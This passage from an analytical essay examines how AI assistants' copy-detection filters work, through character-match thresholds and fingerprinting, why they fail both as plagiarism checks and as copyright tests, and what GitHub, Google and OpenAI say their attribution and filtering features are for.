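The longest phrase the two sentences share is "harbour towns", which is 13 characters including the space. A filter set at 150 characters would let the second sentence through, and the sentence probably wouldn't infringe copyright, because the chatbot used the historian's idea but not its expression. But a student who presented that explanation as original would be plagiarising the historian. Lowering the threshold to 13 characters would catch the sentence but would not help much, because the filter would also catch almost all other writing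 about harbour towns.

Software that tolerates small edits is somewhat better at finding copies. Codeium claims that exact matching over 150 or so characters fails after minor changes, such as an added comment or a renamed variable, but that its own fingerprint method still works. The company is describing its own product, but Gurioli and colleagues found a similar advantage for fingerprints when programmers had renamed variables. These methods can find a lightly disguised copy of the date function, but they would still miss the historian's argument because it shares almost no wording with the student's version.

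Experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study found this kind of borrowing in AI-written research proposals. A developer's system could still produce similar proposals even if its filter worked perfectly.

A fixed threshold can also fail as a copyright test. The 15 words of song lyrics that the Munich court protected would normally be well under 150 characters, while a long match may contain only standard code or legal boilerplate that nobody owns. Copyright law has no minimum number of characters, so any threshold a developer chooses is a compromise between missed copies and false alarms.

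### What companies give as their reasons

Companies have publicly explained some of these choices, though they prefer to publish motives that reflect well on them. GitHub says code referencing is meant to give programmers transparency and let them make informed decisions. It had said in 2022 that blocking matches "doesn't address all use cases". Google says its coding citations are meant to help users comply with licences.

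A few documents mention legal risk more directly. Halas's forum post quotes Gemini documentation that attributed a recitation stop to content that "potentially contains copyright violations". The current reference says only that Google's software flagged the content "for recitation reasons". OpenAI's 2025 indemnity for business customers also included a condition about its citation and filtering features, so its lawyers evidently thought those features affected the company's risk.

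In *Cox*, GitHub and Microsoft joined Google and others in asking the Supreme Court to require "conscious, culpable conduct" before holding a provider liable. GitHub was worried about false or incomplete takedown notices for code that its users upload, and its statement does not discuss Copilot. The statement is good evidence that GitHub cares about liability based on knowledge, but weak evidence of why Copilot shows or hides a particular match.

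The dates also don't show whether GitHub was responding to developers' requests, fear of litigation, or both. GitHub added the blocking option about five months before programmers sued over Copilot, so it wasn't responding to that lawsuit, though it may have been trying to prevent one. It announced the plan to show matches on 1 November 2022, the same month they sued.

No available document shows a developer hiding a source because naming it would create evidence or knowledge. That motive is inferred from how the law works and from the secrecy of commercial training data. The UK's new rule can help test how much legal pressure matters. Google must now credit publishers clearly in AI search for users in the UK but has no such general duty in the United States. If its credits improve for UK users and stay the same for US users, the law is the most likely explanation.
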